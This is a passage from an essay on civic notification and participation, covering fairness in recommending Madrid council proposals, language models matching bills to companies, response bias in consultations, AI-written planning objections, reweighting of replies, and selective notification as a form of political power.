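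Generalized Cross Entropy (GCE) measures how far the mix of categories in the recommendations is from a target mix that somebody has chosen:

GCE = 1 / (β(1 − β)) × [Σ *p*(*a*)^β × *q*(*a*)^(1 − β) − 1]

Here *p*(*a*) is the target share for category *a*, *q*(*a*) is that category's share of the recommendations, weighted by nDCG gain, and the sum runs over the three categories. The researchers set β to 2, which reduces the formula to −½ × [Σ *p*²/*q* − 1]. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches have more negative scores.

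In the first campaign's test data, 6.7% of proposals were in the minority category, 10.3% were NIMBY and 83.0% were other. Suppose a list has exactly that mix and the target is equal thirds, so each *p*² is 1/9. Dividing 1/9 by the three shares gives 1.66, 1.08 and 0.13, which add up to 2.87. Subtracting 1, halving the result and changing the sign gives a score of about −0.94. More than half of the 2.87 comes from the smallest category, because the formula divides by each category's share. Underrepresenting a small group therefore lowers the score much more than slightly overrepresenting a large one.

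Alonso-Cortés and colleagues used five targets: equal thirds, the mix in the test data, 80% minority, 80% NIMBY, and 45% for each of those two. Their averages over the four campaigns were:

| Method | nDCG | Equal thirds | Test-data mix | 80% minority | 80% NIMBY | 45% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.004 | −1.264 | −0.007 | −3.806 | −5.151 | −2.604 |
| Most commenters | 0.096 | −1.932 | −0.031 | −10.243 | −2.605 | −3.817 |
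| Most comments | 0.078 | −1.005 | −0.011 | −4.716 | −2.702 | −2.125 |
| Item-based | 0.020 | −1.034 | −0.004 | −3.974 | −3.626 | −2.181 |
| User-based | 0.030 | −0.954 | −0.005 | −3.888 | −3.237 | −2.034 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.068 | −2.071 | −0.018 | −7.292 | −6.393 | −4.077 |
| Bayesian personalised ranking | 0.035 | −1.270 | −0.028 | −4.482 | −4.496 | −2.611 |
| Content: category | 0.008 | −1.600 | −0.007 | −6.388 | −4.543 | −3.219 |
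| Content: topic | 0.013 | −1.757 | −0.010 | −6.399 | −5.450 | −3.505 |
| Content: location | 0.010 | −1.157 | −0.006 | −3.549 | −4.774 | −2.407 |
| Item hybrid: category | 0.008 | −1.633 | −0.008 | −6.617 | −4.509 | −3.280 |
| Item hybrid: topic | 0.020 | −1.864 | −0.012 | −6.605 | −5.873 | −3.701 |
| Item hybrid: location | 0.017 | −1.225 | −0.020 | −2.989 | −5.726 | −2.529 |
| User hybrid: category | 0.028 | −1.352 | −0.007 | −6.228 | −3.242 | −2.764 |
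| User hybrid: topic | 0.037 | −1.319 | −0.007 | −6.035 | −3.237 | −2.702 |
| User hybrid: location | 0.027 | −1.387 | −0.018 | −6.780 | −2.882 | −2.824 |

(Bayesian personalised ranking is a collaborative method that learns to put proposals a user commented on above ones she didn't.)

Ranking by the number of people who had commented was the most accurate method. In lists of 50, it found 21.7% of the hidden comments, compared with 12.0% for matrix factorisation and 1.4% for random lists. But it did worst on the target of 80% minority proposals, scoring −10.243. A single list would get about that score if minority proposals had 3% of the weight, roughly half their share of the test data.

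*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to favour items that already receive much attention. The Madrid test probably rewarded this bias, because the site put proposals with many votes near the top of the page, where more people saw and commented on them. An algorithm that predicts comments from popularity is therefore partly predicting the effect of the page layout, and its accuracy is weak evidence of what people would have picked from a shuffled list.

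Measuring popularity by the total number of comments, including repeat comments from the same person, reduced accuracy somewhat but more than halved the deviation from the minority target. Perhaps a few people argue at length under those proposals while most users ignore them.

Alonso-Cortés and colleagues recommend hybrids that use location, since people in the same district tend to share concerns. Their results only partly support this. The only two methods that beat random lists on the minority target both used location, but the hybrid that compared users by location scored −6.780, one of the worst results. The best method on the minority target had an nDCG of 0.017, less than a fifth of the popularity ranking's, and was among the worst on the NIMBY target. The two popularity rankings did best on the NIMBY target, probably because many people join arguments about noise and rubbish.

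The experiment has other limits. The researchers replayed old data, so nobody saw the recommendations or reacted to them. They counted angry comments as interest, just like enthusiastic ones, which is reasonable for alerts, because opponents need to hear about a proposal too, but bad for guessing what people would like. They removed users who had never commented, so the results don't cover the people who are hardest to serve. Of the 1,549 proposals in the minority category, 709 are about children and only nine are about people with mental disorders, so a method could do well on the category as a whole while doing badly on those nine.

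More important for notices, GCE measures which proposals are recommended but not which citizens see them. An algorithm could score a perfect 0 while showing every proposal about wheelchair access only to people who can walk.

### One list for everyone

Most participation platforms give everyone the same choice of sorted lists, with no personalisation. Janssens and Van De Putte looked at eight of them. Adhocracy+, OpenStad and Your Priorities put the newest proposals first by default, Decidim and Parta shuffle them, and Consul's list of citizen proposals favours those that gained the most support in recent days. Six of the eight let users sort by most approvals. The platforms rarely gave a reason for their choice.

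Each simple rule has a drawback. Sorting by date rewards people who post at the right moment or repost the same idea every other day. Shuffling is fair to proposals but ignores what earlier readers have learned, and a reader whose first twenty proposals are all weak may not come back. Sorting by approvals doesn't solve these problems with shuffling, although it appears to, and Janssens and Van De Putte focus mostly on why.

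In one example, 100 users fall into three groups. Forty-five approve proposals A1 to A10, 35 approve B1 to B10, and 20 approve C1 to C10. Sorting by approvals puts all ten A proposals first, then the Bs, then the Cs, although fewer than half the users approve any of the As. Anyone who stops after three proposals sees only As. A proportional list would start A, B, A, B, C, roughly matching the sizes of the groups. A list designed so that as many users as possible find a proposal they approve near the top would start A, B, C.

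Janssens and Van De Putte think a shortlist that goes to a committee or a vote should be proportional. They prefer the widest coverage while people are still discussing, because deliberation is supposed to expose everyone to every serious point of view, however few people hold it. A related formal idea in social choice theory, justified representation, guarantees some representation to every large enough group with a shared preference.

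Approvals may indicate quality, which is the best argument for using them. Janssens and Van De Putte reply that this works only if voters judge independently, are about equally good at judging and find every proposal equally easy to judge, which is unlikely when whole neighbourhoods back their own ideas. Raw counts also don't account for how many people read each proposal. A proposal with 60 approvals from 2,000 readers would rank above one with 40 approvals from 50 readers, and the higher position would then bring it more readers.

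Personal feeds would solve part of the problem, since the third group would see the C proposals. But the other two groups still wouldn't, and a council would hear about those proposals only from people who already liked them.

Hausladen (2026), in *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting*, checked how cities had set up Consul for their budgets. She concludes that popularity, recency and comment counts dominate the available orderings. But her audit lists a random order as the default in every city, so the damage depends on how many users switch away from it, which nobody seems to have measured. In 2025, Munich admitted 459 proposals and sent only the 20 with the most likes to the final vote. About 69% of the proposals submitted that year had no comments. In 2026, a single account wrote around 40% of the comments, mostly under its own proposals and those of one other account, so anyone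 sorting by comments was partly seeing that person's choices.

In Hausladen's alternative, FairFeed, residents say what they care about. In the prototype, a person describes her interests in ordinary words, a language model turns the description into lists of things she wants and wants to avoid, and she corrects the lists. This avoids Consul's empty page. A proposal then scores 1 if it matches her topic and 0.3 if it doesn't, plus 0.5 if fewer than half the average number of people have seen it, minus a penalty that grows as people reject it. Before any penalties, a neglected proposal on another topic scores 0.8, so the boost never lifts it above a proposal on her topic, which scores at least 1.

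Hausladen tested the ranking on 7,134 simulated residents. Every proposal reached a minimum level of visibility under FairFeed, compared with 98% under a random order and only 7 to 8% when she sorted by newest or most commented. Simulated residents using FairFeed also backed an average of 1.4 proposals beyond the one that had brought them to the site, compared with about 0.7 under the other orders.

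Those extra votes are partly built into the model, because the simulated residents prefer proposals on the topic that brought them there and FairFeed ranks by the same topic. Real people have narrower and odder interests, and Hausladen plans to test the system on them next. The visibility result depends less on the assumption about preferences, but random order achieved nearly the same result without using any information about the residents.

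Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion, shows participants short statements written by other participants, one at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. It deliberately picks each statement partly at random. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the software is more likely to pick statements that help show where people stand, that seem likely to produce consensus, or that are new. It is less likely to pick statements that many people pass on, since these may be unclear or off the point. The project admits that this might also penalise experts who write in technical language. According to the project's *Semi Randomly*, any statement the moderators have let in may still appear to anyone at any time.

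Polis selects statements based on what the group's answers will reveal, rather than on a guess about what a participant would find interesting, and it publishes the considerations behind its weights. An alert service could adopt part of this approach by choosing, say, one notice in ten at random from everything pending. Some of those emails would bore people. But since the service's predictions played no part in choosing them, the replies would show the operator whether it had been missing decisions people care about.

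### Language models that match bills to clients

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested whether a language model could do the first part of a lobbyist's job, which is identifying bills that might affect a company. He gave the model the title, subjects and summary of a bill in the US Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing. He asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the bill might affect the company, with an explanation and a confidence level.

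OpenAI's text-davinci-003 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 pairs, compared with 52.2% for the model it had just replaced. But most bills don't concern most companies, so always answering "no" would have been right 70.9% of the time. The newer model got only about 20 more pairs right than a system that never sends an alert. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it treats a missed bill and a false alarm as equally bad, while a lobbyist would rather skim five irrelevant bills than miss one that bans her client's product.

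The model was also overconfident. It gave a confidence above 90% for 433 of the pairs and was right on 79% of them. *LegalBench* (2023), a widely used set of legal reasoning tests, later included the task.

Nay also had the model write to the bill's sponsor on the company's behalf. Its letter for Alkermes, a drug maker, warmly supported a bill that would make the government negotiate drug prices. The letters served the company better once he told the model that the firm wanted to maximise profits and generally disliked regulation. So the model could identify that a bill mattered to a company without working out what the company would want.

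Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*. They built a dataset, PolicyCast, from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and asked models which types of organisation each policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. They scored the models' answers about who was affected with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged types that were affected with the share of affected types that the model flagged.

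Le and colleagues got the best result, 0.62, from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they had trained on earlier cases. The same model scored 0.10 before training. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.42 and 0.43 when given only instructions and similar past policies. The past policies raised those scores a little, but only by making the models more cautious, so that they raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the affected groups. This is usually a bad trade-off for a system that sends notices.

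On a finer list of 34 roles, such as chipmakers, asking about all of them in one prompt scored 0.05 to 0.14 higher than asking about each separately. A service that considers each subscriber in isolation may therefore lose useful comparisons. More background didn't always help, although Nay had expected much higher accuracy if the model knew more about the company. When Le and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 detailed profiles, its score for telling benefit from harm fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Labelled examples from past policies then raised it to 0.72.

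People also disagree about the right answers. Two annotators labelled the same 90 pairs of organisation and policy as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, and agreed on 72% of them. When both chose benefit or harm, they agreed 95% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether an effect was clear enough to count, which a notification system also has to decide. All the models in these two tests are now old, so current tools probably do better than the scores suggest, but a stronger model can't remove people's disagreement about what counts as an effect.

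Companies can already buy this kind of matching. FiscalNote had nearly 4,000 customers in June 2025, when it announced new AI alerts (FiscalNote, 2025). That December, it added bill summaries that clients can tailor to their industry, locations and policy priorities (FiscalNote, 2025). Its sales page also advertises an assistant that describes a bill's relevance to the subscriber's organisation "in seconds".

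Newsrooms have built their own tools. CalMatters, a California news organisation, collects every word spoken in the state's public legislative meetings, along with bills, votes and donations, and uses AI to send reporters tip sheets on possible stories, according to the Online Journalism Awards. Ryan Sabalow, who reports for the project, told the National Press Foundation that journalists still need sources and need to know how deals get made behind the scenes. The Online Journalism Awards also describes a San Francisco Chronicle tool that checks government sites every hour, transcribes new recordings and emails a reporter when a chosen keyword comes up. These alerts arrive after the meeting, so they help the public only if a reporter writes the story before the final decision.

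The tools available to residents are mostly simpler. Civilio NJ, a service announced for New Jersey, is meant to send residents plain-language alerts on issues they choose to follow, much like the agenda alerts that mySociety featured. Ryan Campbell told Racket that he wanted his Minneapolis site to show "every bill that could hit a single person", but residents have to work out for themselves which bills would affect them.

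Civic Sunlight's free newsletters on council meetings had more than 1,000 subscribers by May 2025. Its co-founder Tom Cochran put their accuracy at 90 to 95% in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025). If that means 5 to 10% of items contain an error, a ten-item newsletter would be free of errors 35 to 60% of the time. One issue for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the council had approved money for a sports field, when it had only discussed doing so. A resident who believed that would have had no reason to write to the council, although the decision was still open. Cochran's figure does not measure whether the summaries reached the people who needed them.

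Nay thought cheap AI might help charities and ordinary citizens more than rich organisations, which could already afford lobbyists. He published his code, and anyone can now paste an agenda into a chatbot and ask what it means for them. But a company pays someone to describe its interests and watch every agenda, and few residents have time to do that themselves.

### Interest, response and stake

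A relevance score can represent the interest a person has shown, how likely she is to respond, or how much she has at stake. Follows on Consul record interest. The labels used by Nay and by Le and colleagues were meant to measure stakes, though for organisations. A comment in Madrid shows interest but is also a response, and only someone who had seen the proposal could have made it.

For example, a plan might move a bus stop 300 metres up a hill. A transport enthusiast who follows every bus proposal has shown the most interest. A former councillor who answers most of his emails is the most likely to respond. A woman who uses a wheelchair and catches the bus there every morning has the most at stake, and she may not have an account on the site.

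Likelihood of response is a flawed target because some people would respond without an alert. Suppose an alert raises the former councillor's chance of writing in from 60% to 65%, and the wheelchair user's from 0 to 10%. Alerting her would produce twice as many extra responses on average, but a system that ranked people by their predicted response rate would put him far ahead. An operator can measure how many extra responses alerts produce only by withholding some at random and comparing response rates.

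Follows, clicks and replies leave records, so an operator can easily train a model on them and check its predictions within days. There is no such record of how much a decision matters to someone, so somebody has to judge it from the proposal and the facts of the person's life. Even Le's annotators, who were judging organisations with public records, disagreed on more than a quarter of cases. A system trained on clicks and replies could become very good at predicting both and still never tell the woman at the bus stop that her stop is moving. Operators may be tempted to treat its predictions as a measure of relevance anyway, because the training data is easier to get.

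## Why the people who respond differ from the people who are told

A system that alerts the people most likely to reply will collect plenty of replies, but those replies may give the decision maker a poor idea of what the town thinks. *Response bias* is the gap between the views of respondents and those of everyone affected that arises because some people are more likely to respond than others. Survey researchers usually call this non-response bias. The choice of whom to notify can widen or narrow this gap.

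### A town of 10,000

Suppose an invented town is considering new flats, and its residents fall into three groups:

| Group | People | In favour | Respond if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby owners | 400 | 20% | 25% |
| Renters | 1,600 | 75% | 5% |
| Others | 8,000 | 55% | 1% |

Support in the whole town is 56.8%, since 80 owners, 1,200 renters and 4,400 others are in favour. Nobody responds without a notice, and the council can send only 1,000. To keep things simple, the people who respond in each group have the same mix of views as the rest of their group. Here is the average result of several ways of choosing recipients, along with what would happen if the council could afford to tell everyone:

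| Who gets a notice | Owners / renters / others notified | Responses | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely responders | 400 / 600 / 0 | 130 | 33% |
| A random selection | 40 / 160 / 800 | 26 | 48% |
| A mix that makes responses match the town | 2 / 38 / 960 | 12 | 57% |
| Owners only | 400 / 0 / 0 | 100 | 20% |
| Renters only | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 50 | 75% |
| Everyone (10,000 notices) | 400 / 1,600 / 8,000 | 260 | 48% |

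A council deciding on proposed flats wants as many replies as possible, so it sends its 1,000 notices to all 400 owners and to 600 renters. It hears from 100 owners, 20 of whom support the flats, and from 30 renters, 22 or 23 of whom do. Only about a third of the replies support the flats, even though most of the town wants them.

Random notices do better, but a narrow majority of replies still oppose the flats, with 48% in favour. Owners are 4% of the people notified but send 10 of the 26 replies. Telling the whole town brings ten times as many replies but the same 48% support, because owners are still far more likely to write in. So the council can't correct unequal response by sending more notices or choosing recipients at random, though a lottery may be fair for other reasons.

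To get replies that match the town, the council has to notify each group in proportion to its size divided by its response rate, which means about 2 owners, 38 renters and 960 others. The replies then match the town on average, but there are only 12 of them, and there is about a 22% chance that opponents will outnumber supporters among them. There is also a 56% chance that neither owner replies, in which case the council could miss things that only neighbours know about the site, such as where it floods.

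The matched notices therefore reduce bias but bring in far fewer replies. With only 12, chance alone would typically put the result about 14 percentage points from the true figure. Random notices would typically be off by about 13 points from chance and bias combined, so the matched notices are no more accurate for a single decision. They would be more accurate in a much larger town or over many decisions, where chance errors shrink but bias does not. The 130 replies from likely responders would be off by about 24 points, nearly all of it bias, so collecting more of them would hardly help.

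All this assumes that everyone's view should count equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give more weight to people with more at stake, and the owners may well have more at stake than most. But telling everyone and counting the letters gives the average owner 25 times the influence of someone in the "others" group and five times that of a renter. Those ratios are very unlikely to match the differences in what each group has at stake.

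### Who speaks at planning meetings

Real planning meetings show a similar pattern. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, went through the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. Most of these places record each speaker's name and address, so the researchers could find 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter file. These speakers were nearly 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters. They had voted in 50% of elections, while other voters had voted in 27%. Women made up 43% of the speakers and 51% of other voters. The voter file doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property deeds for the town of Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town but 22% of its 85 speakers.

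Comments on proposals for more than one home were 63% opposed and 14.6% supportive. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. In Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments were supportive.

That gap of about 40 points probably overstates response bias. People can favour affordable housing in general and sincerely object to a particular building, and Einstein and colleagues expected many to do so. Some of the gap may also come from unequal notice. Massachusetts law requires a letter to the owners of property next to a site or opposite it, and to owners one property further away if they are within 300 feet. Everyone else has to spot a newspaper advertisement or a notice in the town hall. We can't tell from the minutes whether Arlington's missing renters ignored the news or never heard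 it.

Martin and Venugopal (2026) studied far more people in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*. They used speech recognition and language models to analyse over 25,000 council meetings held in 115 Californian cities between 2015 and 2024, and matched more than 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year. Some 62% of speakers were white, compared with 46% of other registered voters, and 74% owned their homes, compared with 70%. The difference in home ownership is much smaller than in Arlington, perhaps because these meetings covered all council business. Many more people spoke when land use was on the agenda.

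Neither study measured what the majority who stayed silent thought of the item under discussion. However, *Meetings with Costly Participation*, an earlier study of a regulator's public meetings, found that participants held more extreme views than the regulated population as a whole.

A skewed set of speakers doesn't necessarily change a decision. Councils in the Californian data passed about 99% of the items they voted on, mostly unanimously. Not everyone thinks the skew is a fault, either. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that the public preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling people about the inequality made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter.

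### What invitations can change

If people stay silent because nobody asked them, an invitation should help. Hock, Anderson and Potoski (2013), in *Invitation Phone Calls Increase Attendance at Civic Meetings*, randomly chose which stakeholders in a local issue would get a phone call, and the calls raised attendance. Contact from a council can therefore bring more people in, but the larger group may be just as unrepresentative as before.

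*Countering capture in local politics* (Incerti, 2024) reports eight field experiments that tried to change who took part in council meetings. Incerti sent randomly assigned emails to 19,951 renter households, encouraging them to comment at meetings and support housing growth. Opening a message about the possible downsides of staying out of local politics raised the chance of commenting by 1.4 percentage points over a placebo email. Because so few people comment, the extra comments made up 8% of all comments and 46% of those in favour of housing. If all the extra comments were supportive, the emails raised the supportive share from about 10% to about 17%.

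If the council in the invented town told everyone, a similar rise in the renters' response rate, from 5% to 6.4%, would increase support among the replies from 47.7% to 49.9%. However, Incerti's emails told renters which side to take as well as how to take part, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of notice. The experiments also show how easily a campaigner could use unequal notice on purpose.

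Making it easier for everyone to take part seems to change who responds less than targeting particular people does. During the pandemic, 96 of the Californian cities let residents speak live by video or phone, and 61 of them later went back to in-person comments only. Because they did so at different times, Martin and Venugopal could compare cities that had ended remote access with cities that had not. Ending it reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were, except perhaps in age.

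### When AI makes responding cheap

AI reduces the effort of responding much more than a video link does. Duck reported that Objector, the £45 service that writes planning objections, also makes videos for lobbying councillors. It offers neighbours a £249 crowdfunded package for larger outline schemes, according to Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* Other residents use ChatGPT, and Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) quoted a description of it as "like having a planning solicitor at your fingertips".

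AI can narrow the gap between residents and developers. It can also help people who struggle to put their concerns into words, as Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government Ombudsman, said of complaints to councils. For example, a night nurse might know exactly what is wrong with a delivery bay planned under her window but not which policy to cite.

But a tool that helps residents against developers may not make residents' responses more representative. That depends on whose response rates it raises. Suppose the council in the invented town tells everyone, which without AI brings 260 replies, 48% of them in favour:

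- If AI doubles every group's response rate, the council gets 520 replies and the share in favour stays at 48%.
- If AI adds 10 percentage points to every group's rate, there are 1,260 replies and 55% are in favour, close to the true figure. Most of the new replies come from the 8,000 people who hardly ever wrote in before.
- If only opponents use AI and it doubles their response rate, there are 396 replies and 31% are in favour.

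A product called Objector seems most likely to produce something like the 31%. A general chatbot will write a letter of support as readily as an objection, but the Boston evidence suggests that supporters of a housing project have less reason to ask for one. Remote access in California looks more like the doubling, with more people taking part and roughly the same mix.

Reports from 2026 are mostly about the volume of responses. In *Drowning in AI tide*, an article for the local government magazine The MJ, Peters cited a confirmed AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester. He also pointed out that residents can now have AI scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to them all. Such software both finds the notice and responds to it, so an objection no longer shows that a person read the notice.

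Longwall's newsletter article *How AI is slowing down the planning system* described a Midlands housing application that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, including an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. Another objector accidentally sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation. After getting a draft that covered their own concerns, the objector asked if there was anything else to add, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact. AI had changed the content of the response as well as the effort behind it, so a planner reading the letter would have concluded that this objector was worried about flooding.

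These striking cases don't show how common the problem is. The council-wide figures in Peters are for freedom of information requests, which rose 6% in a year in Telford and Wrekin and 7% in Merton. Those increases are modest, though they would strain a small team. None of these reports compares the mix of supporters and opponents before and after the tools arrived, so we can't tell from them whether AI makes response bias better or worse.

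A case in southern California shows how hard it is to find out who really responded. An air quality agency there received about 20,000 emails before its board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against a rule to phase out gas appliances. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, staff later contacted about 175 of the senders to check that they had written. Five replied, and three of them said they had not. That is good reason for suspicion, but the replies can't be used to estimate how many of the emails were fake, because only 3% of the people contacted answered, and those whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The agency also never established that AI had written the emails.

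Most of the proposed remedies deal with honesty or length. The Planning Inspectorate, which hears planning appeals in England, requires people to declare when they have used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, under its guidance *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, has written instructions for chatbots. Its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* asks them to keep comments on an application to 800–1,000 words, avoid inventing policies or case law, and refuse automated mass submissions. A Californian bill introduced in February 2026 would let agencies ignore comments generated by AI.

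If these measures work, planners will have fewer and better letters to read, but the letters may still come mostly from owners. A ban on AI-written comments could make the imbalance worse, since it would hurt a renter who writes poor English more than it would a retired solicitor. Longwall suggests polling a demographically representative group of residents, which addresses the imbalance, although some people don't answer polls either.

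### Reading everything does not help enough

Councils and ministries can also use AI to keep up with the extra volume. The government's Consult tool, which sorts consultation responses into themes, was tested on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult had an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels. Reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections barely affected the ranking of themes. Checking took a median of 23 seconds per response. At that speed, one person could check the themes on all 1,588 Manchester objections in about ten hours, if councils used such a tool for planning applications.

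Consult could save the government a lot of money. DSIT estimates that analysing a consultation by existing methods costs up to £100,000, and the government runs about 500 a year. But testers have used Consult on only a few live consultations so far.

Being swamped therefore looks easier to solve than response bias. DSIT calls the ranking of themes the key driver of policy recommendations, and that ranking depends on who wrote in. A version of Consult that made no mistakes would still report that most of the 260 replies from the invented town opposed the flats. PlanAI, the similar tool for local plans, doesn't weight views either. MHCLG Digital notes that PlanAI's developers see this as a strength but want decision makers to understand it.

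The number of responses matters less if officials consider only the arguments. Longwall points out that planning officers are supposed to give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do. One letter about a flooded basement is then enough, but the person whose basement flooded may never write. This rule also doesn't protect against response bias when elected councillors count objections, or when a ministry ranks the themes in responses by how many people mentioned them.

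### Reweighting the responses

A decision maker that wants to know what the public thinks can correct the count by *reweighting*, which gives more weight to replies from groups that responded at lower rates. Each reply's weight is the number of people in its group divided by the number of replies from that group.

In the invented town, the 26 replies to random notices come from 10 owners, 8 renters and 8 others. When the replies are weighted, each owner's reply stands for 40 people, each renter's for 200 and each of the others' for 1,000. On average, the weighted replies give the right level of support, 56.8%, instead of 48%.

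The weakness of weighting is that eight people now represent 8,000. If one of them changes her mind, the estimate for the whole town moves by 10 points. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 10,000² ÷ 8,336,000, or about 12. The weighted replies are about as informative as the 12 replies that the matched notices brought in, so weighting afterwards removes the bias with about the same loss of precision as choosing the recipients carefully beforehand.

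Weighting cannot represent a group that sent no replies. When the council writes only to likely responders, it hears from only 100 owners and 30 renters. If it weights those two groups by their size, estimated support rises from 33% to 64%, because the council has assumed that the other 8,000 people think like a blend of owners and renters. If the council instead told everyone and weighted the 260 replies, its typical error would fall to about 4.5 points. When notices go by email, which costs almost nothing, this is probably the best option in the example.

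Reweighting also requires the council to know who wrote each reply. Suppose 5 of the 10 owners who replied to the random notices leave out their addresses, and the council counts them among the others. Each of those 5 owners then stands for about 615 people instead of 40. The weighted estimate is now 46%, further from the truth than the raw count.

Researchers run into this problem even with speakers who give their names in public. Martin and Venugopal could match about 68% of the names that their software classed as white to a voter record, but only 55% of those it classed as African. Weights based on the matched names would miss more of the people who were already scarce. Some people also comment more than once. Greenwich received 3,000 comments on its local plan from 600 respondents, according to MHCLG Digital, so an analyst who weighted comments instead of people would count the most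 frequent commenters five or ten times.

AI makes it harder to trust that people who comment are who they say they are. The Developer's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* reported that police were looking into two further cases of objections faked with AI. If a council gave renters' letters extra weight, forgers would have more reason to invent renters. Nader Afzalan, a planning academic quoted by Planning Magazine, suggests asking people who comment for their postcode or their connection to the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly. The answers would help councils weight responses as well as detect fraud, but each extra question may put off some of the people a council most wants to hear from.

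Even with perfect records, weighting works only if the people who respond in each group think like the people in the group who don't. We assumed this for the invented town, but it may not hold in real ones. If the 1% of others who replied were 35% in favour, while their group as a whole was 55% in favour, the weighted estimate would be about 41% however many replies came in.

The Boston data suggest that this is a serious problem. Einstein and colleagues found that age and sex helped predict who spoke at meetings, but not which speakers opposed new housing. Infrequent voters were scarce at the meetings, but those who spoke were more likely than other speakers to be opposed. Reweighting the comments by age, sex and voting history would therefore probably have made the public look slightly more hostile to housing, although most voters in those towns had backed the affordable housing law. Weighting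 by home ownership might have worked better, but the researchers had that information for only 85 speakers in one town.

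## Selective notification as a form of power

In the invented town, the council could have made residents look opposed to the flats by writing only to owners, or in favour of them by writing only to renters. No resident would have changed their mind, and every reply would have been sincere. Whoever chooses the recipients can therefore sway a decision in either direction, deliberately or by accident.

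### What the sender changes

A sender has the power of selective notification if it can change the outcome of a pending decision by choosing which of the people entitled to respond learn of it in time. The sender affects who knows about the decision, but does not change anyone's preferences about the outcome, anyone's rights, or the options open to the decision maker.

Other ways of influencing a decision change something else:

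| Form of influence | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective notification | Who knows in time | A council tells the pub's neighbours about the planned flats but not the people who need a flat |
| Persuasion | What people want | A leaflet convinces the neighbours that flats would ruin the street |
| Agenda setting | Which options are open | Councillors choose between flats and a derelict pub, and nobody may propose a clinic |
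| Secrecy | Whether any outsider knows | The council settles the matter in private and announces it afterwards |
| Voter suppression | Whether people who know can respond | A county closes the only polling station in the renters' part of town |

Real messages often combine notification with persuasion or suppression. An email headed "Save our pub, comment by Friday" both notifies and persuades, and a text giving the wrong date for a vote is closer to suppression than to notification.

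Extra voters change an election's result directly, whereas extra respondents to a consultation change the decision maker's impression of what the public thinks. A councillor can read 130 honest letters and still get a false idea of the town's views.

To say that a sender changed the outcome, we also need to compare it with what would have happened if everyone entitled to respond had been told. This is a better comparison than telling nobody, because even then some people always find out, usually those with time to watch the council.

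### Fire alarms

In 1984, the political scientists Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to make little effort to monitor federal agencies. They argued that legislators could inspect agencies themselves, through "police patrols", but that relying on "fire alarms" took less effort. Fire alarms let citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain when it does something they dislike. Groups can't object to an agency's plans if they haven't heard about them, so whoever decides which groups are told also influences which complaints reach Congress.

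McCubbins developed the idea with Roger Noll and Barry Weingast in 1987, and they restated it two years later in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*. The paper begins with the difficulty of reversing an agency's decision. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a compromise about air pollution, and the agency then adopts a stricter rule. If one of the three prefers the stricter rule, it can block any law that would restore the compromise, so the other two need to hear about the rule before the agency adopts it.

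Formal rulemaking, the most elaborate American procedure for making regulations, gives advance warning of a change. An agency has to announce that it is considering the change, ask for views, hold a hearing where witnesses face cross-examination, and support its final rule with evidence. McCubbins and colleagues argue that politicians want the delay critics usually complain about, because it gives the coalition that passed the original law time to mobilise its supporters.

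Procedures can also "stack the deck" for chosen groups. An agency with money to help poorly organised people take part depends less on well-organised groups. The burden of proof also affects who has influence. A drug company had to show that its product was safe before selling it, while a regulator had to show that a chemical was dangerous before banning it, which gave chemical companies more influence. Legislators only have to know whose wishes should count, not which decisions they will want in ten years' time. Policy will then follow those groups as their wishes change, which McCubbins and colleagues compare to an autopilot.

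Similarly, a council that sets up an alert list chooses who will find it easiest to speak on every planning application, without choosing the outcome of any particular one.

The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Early notice gives a group a chance to influence a decision but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the public comment process for a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, agrees that Congress can make access easier for the groups it wants to help, but points out that the people who raise alarms are affected by the decision. Their reports are therefore not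 neutral, and an agency may have reasons to listen to somebody else.

### Control by adding voters

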